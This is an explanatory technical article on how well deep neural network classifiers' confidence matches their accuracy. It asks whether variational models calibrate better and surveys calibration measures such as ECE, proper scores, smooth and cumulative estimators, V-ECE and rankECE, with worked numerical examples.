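# Calibration of uncertainty in deep neural networks, and whether variational models do better

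## What calibration means, and three uses of the word variational

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. If a weather service is calibrated, rain falls on 80% of the days when it forecasts an 80% chance. The same idea applies to a classifier, a program that assigns an input such as a photograph or a sentence to one of several classes. Most classifiers of images and text are now deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of arithmetic. Fitting the network to labelled examples sets the constants in that arithmetic, called weights. The network outputs a probability for every class, and people act on those probabilities, for instance when a hospital sends low-confidence cases to a physician for review.

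*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that the deep networks of the day were more confident than accurate. Researchers have looked for better-calibrated models ever since, and one group of candidates is called "variational". These models use a probability distribution for some internal quantity where an ordinary network uses a single value, so one might expect their predicted probabilities to be more realistic. But researchers use "variational" for at least three different constructions, and results for one are weak evidence about the others.

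### From class scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the class score. Scores can be negative or very large, so the network converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here x is the input, zₖ is the score of class k and n is the number of classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Confidence can change a good deal while the prediction stays the same. For example, doubling all three scores keeps their order but raises the probability of cat to 87%.

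Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

When a network is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are right. A network is overconfident when its average confidence is above its accuracy and underconfident when it is below. The most common summary figure, the expected calibration error (ECE), averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs that an image network mislabels with confidences of 83% and 88%. Two such errors don't show whether the network is calibrated, because calibration is a property of many predictions together, and even a calibrated network is wrong on about one in six of the predictions it makes with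 83% confidence.

The condition above looks only at the predicted class. A stronger version covers the whole list of probabilities. In the notation of Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, it reads

P(Y = k | f(X) = p) = pₖ, for every class k and every list of probabilities p,

where f(X) is the classifier's full output and Y the true class. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, show why the difference can matter. Suppose two classifiers in a car both put 90% on "no creature" for the same image, but one puts the remaining 10% on "person" and the other puts it on "animal". Their confidence is identical, yet the right way to drive may not be. The same work constructs a classifier with three classes and six equally frequent outputs that passes the weaker test and fails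 the stronger one:

| Predicted probabilities | Actual class frequencies | How often the predicted class is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.0, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.0, 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5 |

Confidence is always 0.6, and the last column averages 0.6, so the top prediction is calibrated. But no row of predictions matches its row of frequencies. In the second row, for example, the first class never occurs, although the classifier gives it a probability of 10%.

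The terminology is inconsistent. Minderer and colleagues call the weaker condition top-label calibration, and according to the thesis *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) it is the most prominent notion in the current literature. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) calls it confidence calibration, and reserves "top-label" for the stricter requirement that the match hold separately for each predicted class, so that "cat at 80%" and "dog at 80%" are each right 80% of the time.

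Neither version measures how much a classifier has learned. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but useless. Vaicenavicius and colleagues show more generally that, however the inputs are grouped, a classifier is calibrated if it reports for each input the true class frequencies within that input's group. With a single group, it always reports the base rates and is, in their words, "calibrated but quite uninformative". With a separate group for every distinct input, it is the ideal classifier. An accurate classifier can also be miscalibrated. For example, a network that is right 95% of the time but always 99% confident is overconfident. Accuracy tables therefore don't show whether a model is calibrated, and they are usually the only results available. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero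 and von der Wense (2026) examined the technical reports of nine recent language-model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar inputs

A probability of 50% can reflect either randomness or lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give even odds in both cases, but only the word can be looked up in advance. Researchers call uncertainty about the coin aleatoric. In classification, it comes from noise in the data, where the same input can have different labels. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge. In practice, this results from too few training examples or an unsuitable type of model, and more data can reduce it. The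 boundary between the two kinds depends on which measurements the input includes, because classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added.

A softmax output combines both into one number, and a calibration test does not separate them. The softmax also divides 100% among the known classes even when the input belongs to none of them, so a network trained on pictures of clothing has to label a handwritten digit as some garment. Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, found that an ordinary network often does this with high confidence. They also note that a familiar input can be uncertain and an unknown one can look certain. A blurred shirt, for example, is familiar but ambiguous, while a digit may resemble a shoe in every feature the network uses. No known class is right for an out-of-distribution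 input, so any high confidence is a mistake, and good calibration on familiar test data does not prevent it.

With language models, "confidence" can mean the softmax probability the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, or how sure the model says it is when asked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the two are not interchangeable, and that one can be calibrated while the other is not. Stated confidence is coarse, and *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) cites a finding that over 78% of replies on a 0–100 scale fall on just three round numbers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers and stated confidences of five open models fixed and changed only the prompt under which they read the token probabilities. In 8 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, this changed which of the two signals had the lower calibration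 error. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could solve each problem in six benchmarks. On factual questions the replies mostly followed one scale of difficulty common to all the models, which differed chiefly in how readily they said yes. Where two models disagreed, the more confident one hardly did better (a mean rank correlation of 0.037 on general-knowledge questions), and among models of similar accuracy the advantage disappeared. A mathematics benchmark seemed to be an exception, but reasoning models were solving its problems before replying. The study found no evidence that a model's stated confidence reflects its own particular abilities, though it relied on single yes-or-no replies and tested whether confidence ranks problems correctly, not whether it matches the frequency of correct answers.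 Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, intervened on models' internal activations and found that stated confidence draws on more than token probabilities. Both results can be true, since stated confidence can draw on other information and still be much the same in every model.

### Discriminative and generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier is discriminative: training fits p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input, directly. A generative classifier works in the opposite direction. For each class it has a model p(x|y) of what inputs of that class look like, and Bayes' rule turns these models into class probabilities:

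p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′)

The prior p(y) is how common class y is, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes y′. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, give the example of two types of earthquake, each with its own model. Suppose the type A model assigns a seismic recording four times the probability that the type B model does. If both types are equally common, the probability that the recording is of a type A earthquake is 80%. If type B is ten times as common as type A, it is 29%.

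Generative models make stronger assumptions about the data than discriminative ones, and Kingma and Welling expect discriminative models to make fewer errors when those assumptions are wrong and data are plentiful. Computation is also a problem, because a generative classifier has to evaluate p(x|y) once for every class, as *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) points out. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports significant gains for generative classifiers on realistic tests of distribution shift (data that differ from the training data), but says that some of them take an impractical amount of computation to run.

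*Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) traces the comparison between generative and discriminative classifiers to Bradley Efron's 1975 analysis of two statistical classifiers and to 2001 work by Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan. Ng and Jordan found that the generative model learns faster from few examples, but the discriminative model eventually reaches a lower error. Their finding concerns accuracy. Calibration has had less attention, and the 2025 paper notes that an earlier analysis of text classifiers did not address it.

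### The variational bound

For images, even p(x|y) is hard to compute. Many deep generative models describe an image by way of a latent code z, a list of numbers that does not appear in the data and from which a network called the decoder reconstructs the image. To get the probability of an image one would have to add up the contributions of all possible codes, and for a large network nobody can do that exactly. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. As Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, explain, one picks a family of manageable distributions and looks for the member closest to the true distribution of the code given the data. The search maximises the variational bound, or ELBO (for "evidence lower bound"):

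log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

In words:

- log p(x), the log-likelihood, is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the input. This is the quantity one would like to maximise.
- q(z | x) is the manageable distribution: given this input, which codes are plausible? A second network, the encoder, computes it.
- E[log p(x | z)] is an average over codes drawn from q. It is high when those codes let the decoder assign a high probability to the actual input.
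- KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q lies from p(z), the distribution of codes before any input is seen. It is never negative, and it acts as a charge on codes that depend heavily on the particular input.

The two sides differ by exactly KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)), which measures how far the approximation is from the true distribution of codes for that input, so a better approximation gives a tighter bound. If a generative classifier uses the bound in place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, its class probabilities are unaffected as long as the gap is the same for every class. If the gap is two units larger for class B than for class A, the odds in favour of A are too high by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

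### What "variational" refers to

Variational generative models of the input, the case just described, include variational autoencoders, which pair an encoder with a decoder, and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* describes how to classify a picture with a diffusion model. One adds noise to the picture, has the network predict that noise once under each class label, and picks the label with the smallest error, using each label's error in place of its bound. Picking the right label only requires the bounds to be in the right order, but calibrated probabilities also require the differences between them to be the right size. Whether they are is an open question.

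A variational latent-variable classifier has a random code but no model of the input. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced a well-known version. The encoder turns the input into a distribution over codes, and a classifier predicts the label from a code drawn at random. In the bound, log p(y|z) replaces log p(x|z), so the code has to help predict the label but need not be enough to reconstruct the image. The KL term, usually with an adjustable weight, limits how much information about the input the code retains. Alemi and colleagues found that such networks resist overfitting, the tendency to fit accidents of the training examples. It is not yet settled whether the random code makes the probabilities themselves more accurate, or whether other ways of regularizing a network would give any such benefit as well.

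In practice, some models mix these two constructions. Mundt and colleagues trained a classifier with a random code and then added a decoder, so that the same network also modelled the input. They call the result generative, but it still predicts the label from the code with a linear classifier and never applies Bayes' rule across classes. Findings about such a hybrid may not hold for a diffusion classifier.

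A variational weight posterior places the uncertainty in the network's weights. Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. Here training ends with a distribution q(w) over the weights, and the bound becomes

log p(data) ≥ E[log p(data | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights and averages the softmax outputs. If one draw gives a class 95% and another gives it 55%, the average is 75%. Draws should agree where the training data constrain the weights and disagree elsewhere, so this construction is aimed most directly at epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation, switches off random parts of the network on each pass and averages the results. Blei and colleagues warn that variational inference generally underestimates the variance of the distribution it approximates because of the objective it optimises.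 In a network, the draws would then agree too often. Experiments are needed to show how much this weakens the hoped-for correction to overconfidence, and whether the remaining improvement justifies running the network many times for each prediction.

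## How calibration is measured and how the measures go wrong

The expected calibration error (ECE) takes only a few lines of code to compute, but a perfectly calibrated model can score badly on it, and a model that cannot tell its easy cases from its hard ones can score almost perfectly. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs to know how the researchers computed the ECE and which other measures to check.

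### A reliability diagram and an ECE, step by step

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions on test data. It makes 600 with confidence 0.95 and gets 90% of them right, 300 with confidence 0.75 and gets 70% right, and 100 with confidence 0.55 and gets 60% right. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, called bins, and assign each prediction to the bin that contains its confidence. With ten bins, the predictions occupy three:

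| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of predictions × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 (underconfident) | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 (overconfident) | 0.015 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 (overconfident) | 0.030 |

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, overconfident bins below it and underconfident bins above it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a few predictions.

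The ECE is the sum of the last column. With n predictions in all and |Bₘ| of them in bin m, the formula is

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in the bin. Here it comes to 0.05. The classifier's average confidence is 0.85 and its accuracy is 0.81, so its overconfidence is only 0.04. The two figures differ because the underconfident group partly offsets the others in the averages, while the ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction. An ECE alone therefore does not say whether a model is too sure of itself or not sure enough.

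For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = maxₘ |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The MCE is 0.05 in the example, but a single prediction can change it greatly. If the classifier makes one more prediction with confidence 0.65 and it is wrong, the MCE rises to 0.65, while the ECE rises by less than 0.001.

### Too few bins and too many

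Researchers want to measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each exact level of confidence. The binned sum only estimates this, so Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated". *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) does the same.

Small bins can make the estimated ECE too high, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, and the tosses are scored in bins of ten. The number of heads in a bin differs from five by about 1.23 on average, so the average gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is about 0.12, and so is the ECE. Adding more bins of ten does not reduce this, because gaps are never negative and so cannot cancel between bins. The ECE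 falls to about 0.04 with 100 tosses per bin and 0.013 with 1,000.

Roelofs and colleagues found the same bias under realistic conditions. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Over a million simulations, the usual ECE with 15 bins was systematically large on samples of 200. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which are the ones researchers hope to find. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives an exact formula for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. If a calibrated forecaster of yes-or-no events spreads its probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, the expected score with K equal bins and n forecasts is very nearly K/(6n). With 15 bins and 1,000 forecasts that is 0.0025, the same as the squared error of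 the miscalibrated classifier in the table.

The bias is smaller on larger test sets, but it still matters for good models. With 10,000 test images and 15 bins of equal size, a calibrated network that is right 95% of the time can have an expected ECE as high as 0.007 by chance, so two networks with ECEs of 0.005 and 0.007 may both be calibrated.

The estimate can also be too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel when they share a bin. With four equal-width bins instead of ten, the groups at 0.55 and 0.75 in the worked example fall into the same bin. That bin's average confidence is 0.70 and its accuracy is 0.675, so its gap is 0.025, and the ECE drops from 0.05 to 0.04. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, apart from sampling noise, binning never overstates the calibration error and can make a badly miscalibrated model look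 perfect. They then measured an image network whose confidence they had already corrected. Its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

ECE can depend heavily on where the bin edges fall. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster gives a probability of rain of 0.501 before every rainy day and 0.499 before every dry one. With ten equal-width bins, an edge at 0.5 separates the two forecasts, and the ECE is 0.499. With 15 bins, both forecasts are in the same bin, and the ECE is zero. The exact error, computed without bins, is 0.499, but it would be zero if the forecaster said 0.5 every day. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) counts this discontinuity among the main defects of ECE, since an arbitrarily small change to a model can change its score drastically.

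When confidence varies continuously, almost every value occurs only once in the test data, and a single right or wrong answer is weak evidence of the accuracy at that value. Chatterjee and Barber state a theorem about the squared error: for any estimator and any sample size, there is some data distribution on which the estimator is wrong by a fixed amount on average. Every practical measure of calibration therefore has to assume that accuracy does not change sharply between neighbouring levels of confidence.

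### How the choice of bins changes rankings

Equal-width bins work poorly for deep networks. Most predictions of a well-trained network have confidence close to 1, so one or two bins typically contribute most of the ECE, as Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. In a two-class problem, confidence is never below 0.5, so half the bins are always empty. The alternative, equal-mass bins, places the edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions, which makes the bins narrower where predictions are denser.

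Nixon and colleagues ranked recalibration methods, which adjust a network's confidence after training, by their calibration error on CIFAR-10. They repeated the ranking with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.37 with equal-width bins and 0.59 with equal-mass bins, where 1 would mean that the number of bins made no difference to the order. Equal-mass bins gave more consistent rankings, but the order still depended a good deal on the number of bins, which is arbitrary. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, warn that the freedom to choose the bins lets an analyst fudge results, on purpose or by accident.

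Roelofs and colleagues also found that equal-mass bins were less biased, and they proposed a way to choose how many to use. Their "sweep" starts with two bins and adds more as long as accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next, since a drop is more likely to be noise than a real feature of the model. When they used it to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten networks, it led to the same choice as a more elaborate reference calculation in seven cases, compared with three for the usual ECE. An older debiased estimator, which estimates and subtracts the part of each bin's gap that is due to chance, worked better than the sweep when the model was perfectly calibrated and worse when it was not. Some recent work has adopted the sweep, including *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026).

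### Probabilities below the top one

ECE is usually computed only for the predicted class, so it does not measure errors in the probabilities of the other classes.

Class-wise error covers these probabilities. For each of K classes, one takes the probability that the model gave that class on every input, sorts the inputs into bins by it, and compares the average probability in each bin with how often the class actually occurred. Nixon and colleagues call the result static calibration error:

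SCE = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_b (n_bk / n) · |acc(b, k) − conf(b, k)|

Here n_bk is the number of inputs in bin b for class k, and acc(b, k) is the share of them that belong to class k. Their adaptive calibration error (ACE) is the same average with equal-mass bins.

How well a method appears to work can depend on whether calibration error is measured for the top label only or for each class. Histogram binning, for example, recalibrates a network by replacing each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin on held-out data. In tests by Nixon and colleagues on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it cut the top-label error (ECE) from 0.067 to 0.015, but the class-wise error only from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning corrects almost exactly what ECE measures, so ECE exaggerates its benefit.

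When there are many classes, class-wise error can hide errors in the few probabilities that matter, because nearly all the others are close to zero and trivially right. Nixon and colleagues therefore consider leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01. Even a class-wise error of zero does not guarantee that the whole list of probabilities is right. The three-class classifier of Vaicenavicius and colleagues, tabulated in the previous section, would have a class-wise error of zero. Yet when it gives the first class 10%, that class occurs either 20% of the time or never, depending on the other two probabilities, and the average is 10%. Testing the full list directly is rarely practical, because the number of bins needed grows very quickly with the number of classes.

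### Proper scoring rules and the Brier decomposition

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score need no bins. Each averages a loss over all predictions. For NLL, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the true class. This loss is 0.05 when p is 0.95, 3.0 when p is 0.05, and infinite when p is zero. The Brier score squares the difference between the probabilities and the outcome, so one very wrong prediction can raise it only by a limited amount. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected loss by reporting them.

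A proper score measures more than calibration, however. For the question of whether the top prediction is right, and with all predictions in a bin sharing one confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into two parts:

Brier = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · (conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ))² + Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · acc(Bₘ) · (1 − acc(Bₘ))

The first sum is the squared calibration error. The second is the refinement term, which is small when the model sorts its predictions into groups that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. More generally, for every proper scoring rule, including NLL, the expected score is a calibration error plus the uncertainty that remains once the prediction is known. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this general form.

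In the worked example every gap is 0.05, so the calibration term is 0.0025. The refinement term is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.141, so nearly all of the Brier score of 0.1435 is unrelated to calibration. The Brier score therefore cannot replace ECE as a measure of calibration. For example, a network that is always 99% confident and right 95% of the time scores 0.049, while one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. The second is perfectly calibrated, but the first gets the better score because it is more accurate.

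ECE cannot replace the Brier score either. Suppose someone changes every confidence in the worked example to 0.81, the overall accuracy. The predictions stay the same, and the ECE falls from 0.05 to zero. But the confidence no longer distinguishes the predictions that are 90% reliable from those that are 60% reliable, and the Brier score rises from 0.1435 to 0.1539.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, used 10,000 ImageNet pictures to estimate the accuracy of a popular vision transformer, a type of image network. They then reported that estimate as the confidence of every prediction on 40,000 other pictures. For comparison, they also applied temperature scaling, the standard one-parameter correction.

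| Version of the network | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 85.1% | 9.42% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.59% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.18% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

On accuracy and ECE alone, the constant wins easily, but NLL and the Brier score show that it has made the probabilities worse. Chidambaram and Ge note that several influential papers report only accuracy and ECE, or put everything else in an appendix. They do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which others have confirmed, but they want every new claim about calibration to come with a proper score. Such a score is easy to report, and a comparison without one is weak evidence.

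A milder version of the same problem could arise with ordinary methods. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, report that common calibration methods often reduce refinement, which they measure by how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. Their own figures are mixed. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, only two of the six training methods aimed at calibration separated the predictions less well than ordinary training. Their argument that calibration and refinement need not conflict is more convincing. If the total Brier score is fixed, one of these two parts can shrink only if the other grows, but a better model lowers the total and can improve both.

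### Smoothing instead of binning

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace bins with a kernel, a weighting function that gives nearby predictions a lot of weight and distant ones almost none, so predictions can no longer fall across bin edges. At each point on the confidence scale, their smooth ECE uses these weights to average the differences between outcome and prediction, then adds up the absolute values of the averages along the scale. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the smooth ECE falls as the kernel gets wider, so the method uses the width that equals the smooth ECE, which a computer finds by repeated halving. The analyst doesn't have to set anything, and the same smoothing produces a reliability diagram with a continuous curve instead of bars.

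The theory behind this work asks how far a model is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one. The forecaster who says 0.499 or 0.501 is very close, because moving each forecast by 0.001 would be enough. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, study a related measure, the smooth calibration error:

smCE = max over ψ of E[ψ(p) · (y − p)]

Here p is the forecast, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and ψ is any weighting between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than p. Since ψ can differ by at most 0.002 between the two forecasts, this forecaster's smCE is about 0.0005, while its ECE is 0.499. Earlier work had shown that smCE is within a factor of two of a version of the distance to calibration, and that no efficient measure can approximate the true distance much better.

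Not every kernel has this property. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) shows that a different kernel-based error tracks the distance to calibration when the kernel is a Laplace function, which has a sharp peak. With a Gaussian kernel of fixed width, this error can be practically zero for a model that is clearly miscalibrated.

Forecasts with a small distance to calibration can still lead to bad decisions. If the forecasts are reversed, so that 0.499 comes before every rainy day and 0.501 before every dry one, the smCE is as small as before, but anyone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 0.5 will be wrong every day. Gopalan and colleagues show that such examples exist however small the smCE is, and that adding a little random noise to the forecasts before acting on them limits the resulting loss. ECE is stricter because it puts an upper bound on the loss a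 person could avoid by reinterpreting the forecasts, but nobody can estimate it efficiently.

Smoothing also doesn't stop ECE from giving uninformative models good scores. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that a model that always predicts the frequency of the most common class gets a good smooth ECE. In the experiment by Chidambaram and Ge, the constant confidence lowered the smooth ECE from 9.44% to 0.18%, almost exactly the same change as in the ordinary ECE.

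### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid both bins and kernels. They sort the predictions by confidence and keep a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence:

Cₖ = (1/n) · Σ (Rⱼ − Sⱼ), summed over the k predictions with the lowest confidence

Sⱼ is the confidence of prediction j, and Rⱼ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is calibrated, the differences between Rⱼ and Sⱼ cancel and the graph of Cₖ stays nearly flat. Where the model is overconfident, the graph slopes down, and the steepness of the slope is the size of the miscalibration. Two numbers summarise the graph, its largest distance from zero and its range (the highest value minus the lowest).

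In the worked example, the running total rises to 0.005 over the 100 underconfident predictions, falls to −0.010 over the next 300 and ends at −0.040, giving a range of 0.045. Chance alone would produce a range of about 0.017 in a calibrated model with the same confidences, so the miscalibration is very probably real. The method's main strength is that the effect of chance on the graph is known and shrinks steadily as data accumulate. With binned ECE, the effect of chance provably never disappears if the bins get narrower while the number of predictions in each stays limited. However, short stretches of overconfidence and underconfidence that alternate along the scale offset one another in the running total, so the range can be small when the ECE is large. The range is a good test of whether a model is miscalibrated, but a less direct measure of how large the typical error is.

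### Estimates that err on the low side

V-ECE, which Berta and colleagues introduced in 2026, starts from the observation that a miscalibrated model leaves room for improvement. Let g be a recalibration function, which replaces each stated probability f with another, and let ℓ be a proper scoring rule. Then

calibration error = E[ℓ(f, Y)] − min over g of E[ℓ(g(f), Y)]

The calibration error is how much the best possible recalibration would lower the loss. The V stands for "variational" because the definition involves a search over functions, but the estimator works for any classifier and has no special connection with variational models.

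With the Brier score as the loss, the formula gives the squared calibration error. To get the ordinary error, with absolute gaps, the authors let the loss depend on the prediction itself. In the two-class case the estimate becomes very simple:

V-ECE = average of sign(ĝ(f) − f) · (y − f)

where ĝ is the fitted recalibration function. All that matters is whether ĝ places the true probability above or below the stated one. The test data are split into five parts, ĝ is fitted on four of them, and the average is taken over the fifth, with each part serving in turn.

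On average over repeated samples, this procedure gives a lower bound on the true calibration error. No fitted ĝ can lower the expected loss by more than the best possible g does, and because the final average uses data not used to fit ĝ, overfitting cannot inflate the estimate. A poor ĝ only lowers the expected estimate. In the worked example, a ĝ that wrongly treated the group at 0.55 as overconfident would lower it from 0.05 to 0.04.

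Binned ECE and most other estimators lack this guarantee because they are plug-in estimates. They fit a curve of accuracy against confidence, then measure its distance from the diagonal on the same data. If a model predicts 0.5 for a fair coin and six of ten tosses come up heads, the fitted value is 0.6 and the plug-in gap is 0.1. V-ECE uses those tosses only to estimate the direction of the error, in this case that 0.5 is too low. It then tests that direction on other tosses, where it is right as often as wrong, so the expected estimate is zero, the true calibration error.

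Berta and colleagues tested this on 344 classifiers of tabular data, drawing new labels from a fitted model so that they knew the true calibration error. For two classes and absolute gaps, most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error on 69% to 98% of the samples. The variants of V-ECE did so on 13% to 34%, since a bound that holds on average can still fail on a particular sample. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate method tested and overestimated the error on only 5% to 10% of samples. The one established alternative for more than two classes, an estimator with a Dirichlet kernel, overestimated it on 99%.

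The advantage is smaller for the measure that most papers report. On two-class problems with absolute gaps, V-ECE in its default form was no more accurate than binned ECE with equal-mass bins, to within statistical error. Estimators that fit and measure on the same data were better at ranking eight models by calibration. V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the true error with two classes and about 72% with more. A V-ECE estimate is useful evidence that a model is miscalibrated, but a low value does not prove that the model is calibrated. The benchmark also contained no image or text classifiers. The method can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. In the worked example these are 0.045 and 0.005. Their sum is the ECE, 0.05, and their difference is the average overconfidence, 0.04.

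Chatterjee and Barber's ranking approach, also from 2026, gets a similar guarantee without fitting anything. They sort the predictions by confidence and multiply the error of each one by the error of its neighbour:

rankECE = (1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − Zᵢ)(Yᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ₊₁)

Z is the stated probability and Y is the outcome, 1 or 0, so each prediction's error is Y − Z. rankECE averages the product of the errors of two neighbours, which have almost the same stated probability but independent outcomes. If the model is calibrated, the product averages zero. If the model assigns a probability of 0.95 and is right 90% of the time, each error averages −0.05 and the product averages 0.0025, the squared gap. In expectation, rankECE never exceeds the squared calibration error, and it is only slightly smaller unless the gap between stated and true probability changes rapidly.

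RankECE was substantially closer to the truth than binned estimates on four language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, where the truth was taken to be a debiased estimate from 50,000 reviews. The quality of the binned estimate depended on the number of bins. Ten bins, for example, worked well for two of the models and inconsistently for the other two.

The drawback of rankECE is that it is noisy. If the confidences within each group of the worked example differed very slightly, so that there were no ties, the expected rankECE would be 0.0025, but its standard error with 1,000 predictions would be about 0.004. It would take nearly 8,000 predictions for the expected value to reach the usual 5% threshold for significance. The cumulative graph can detect the same miscalibration with 1,000 predictions, because most of the miscalibration is in one direction.

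### Interval coverage

When a model predicts a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, there is no predicted class that can be right or wrong. The model gives a range instead, and the counterpart of calibration is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges:

coverage = (1/n) · (number of cases with lowerᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ upperᵢ)

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a model's prediction intervals, and for 90% intervals it should be 90%. If only 840 of 1,000 outcomes fall inside, the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident. A fuller check is to repeat the count at many levels, such as 50%, 80% and 95%, and plot actual against stated coverage, which gives a reliability diagram for continuous predictions. Nixon and colleagues credit Kuleshov and colleagues (2018) with extending ECE to this setting.

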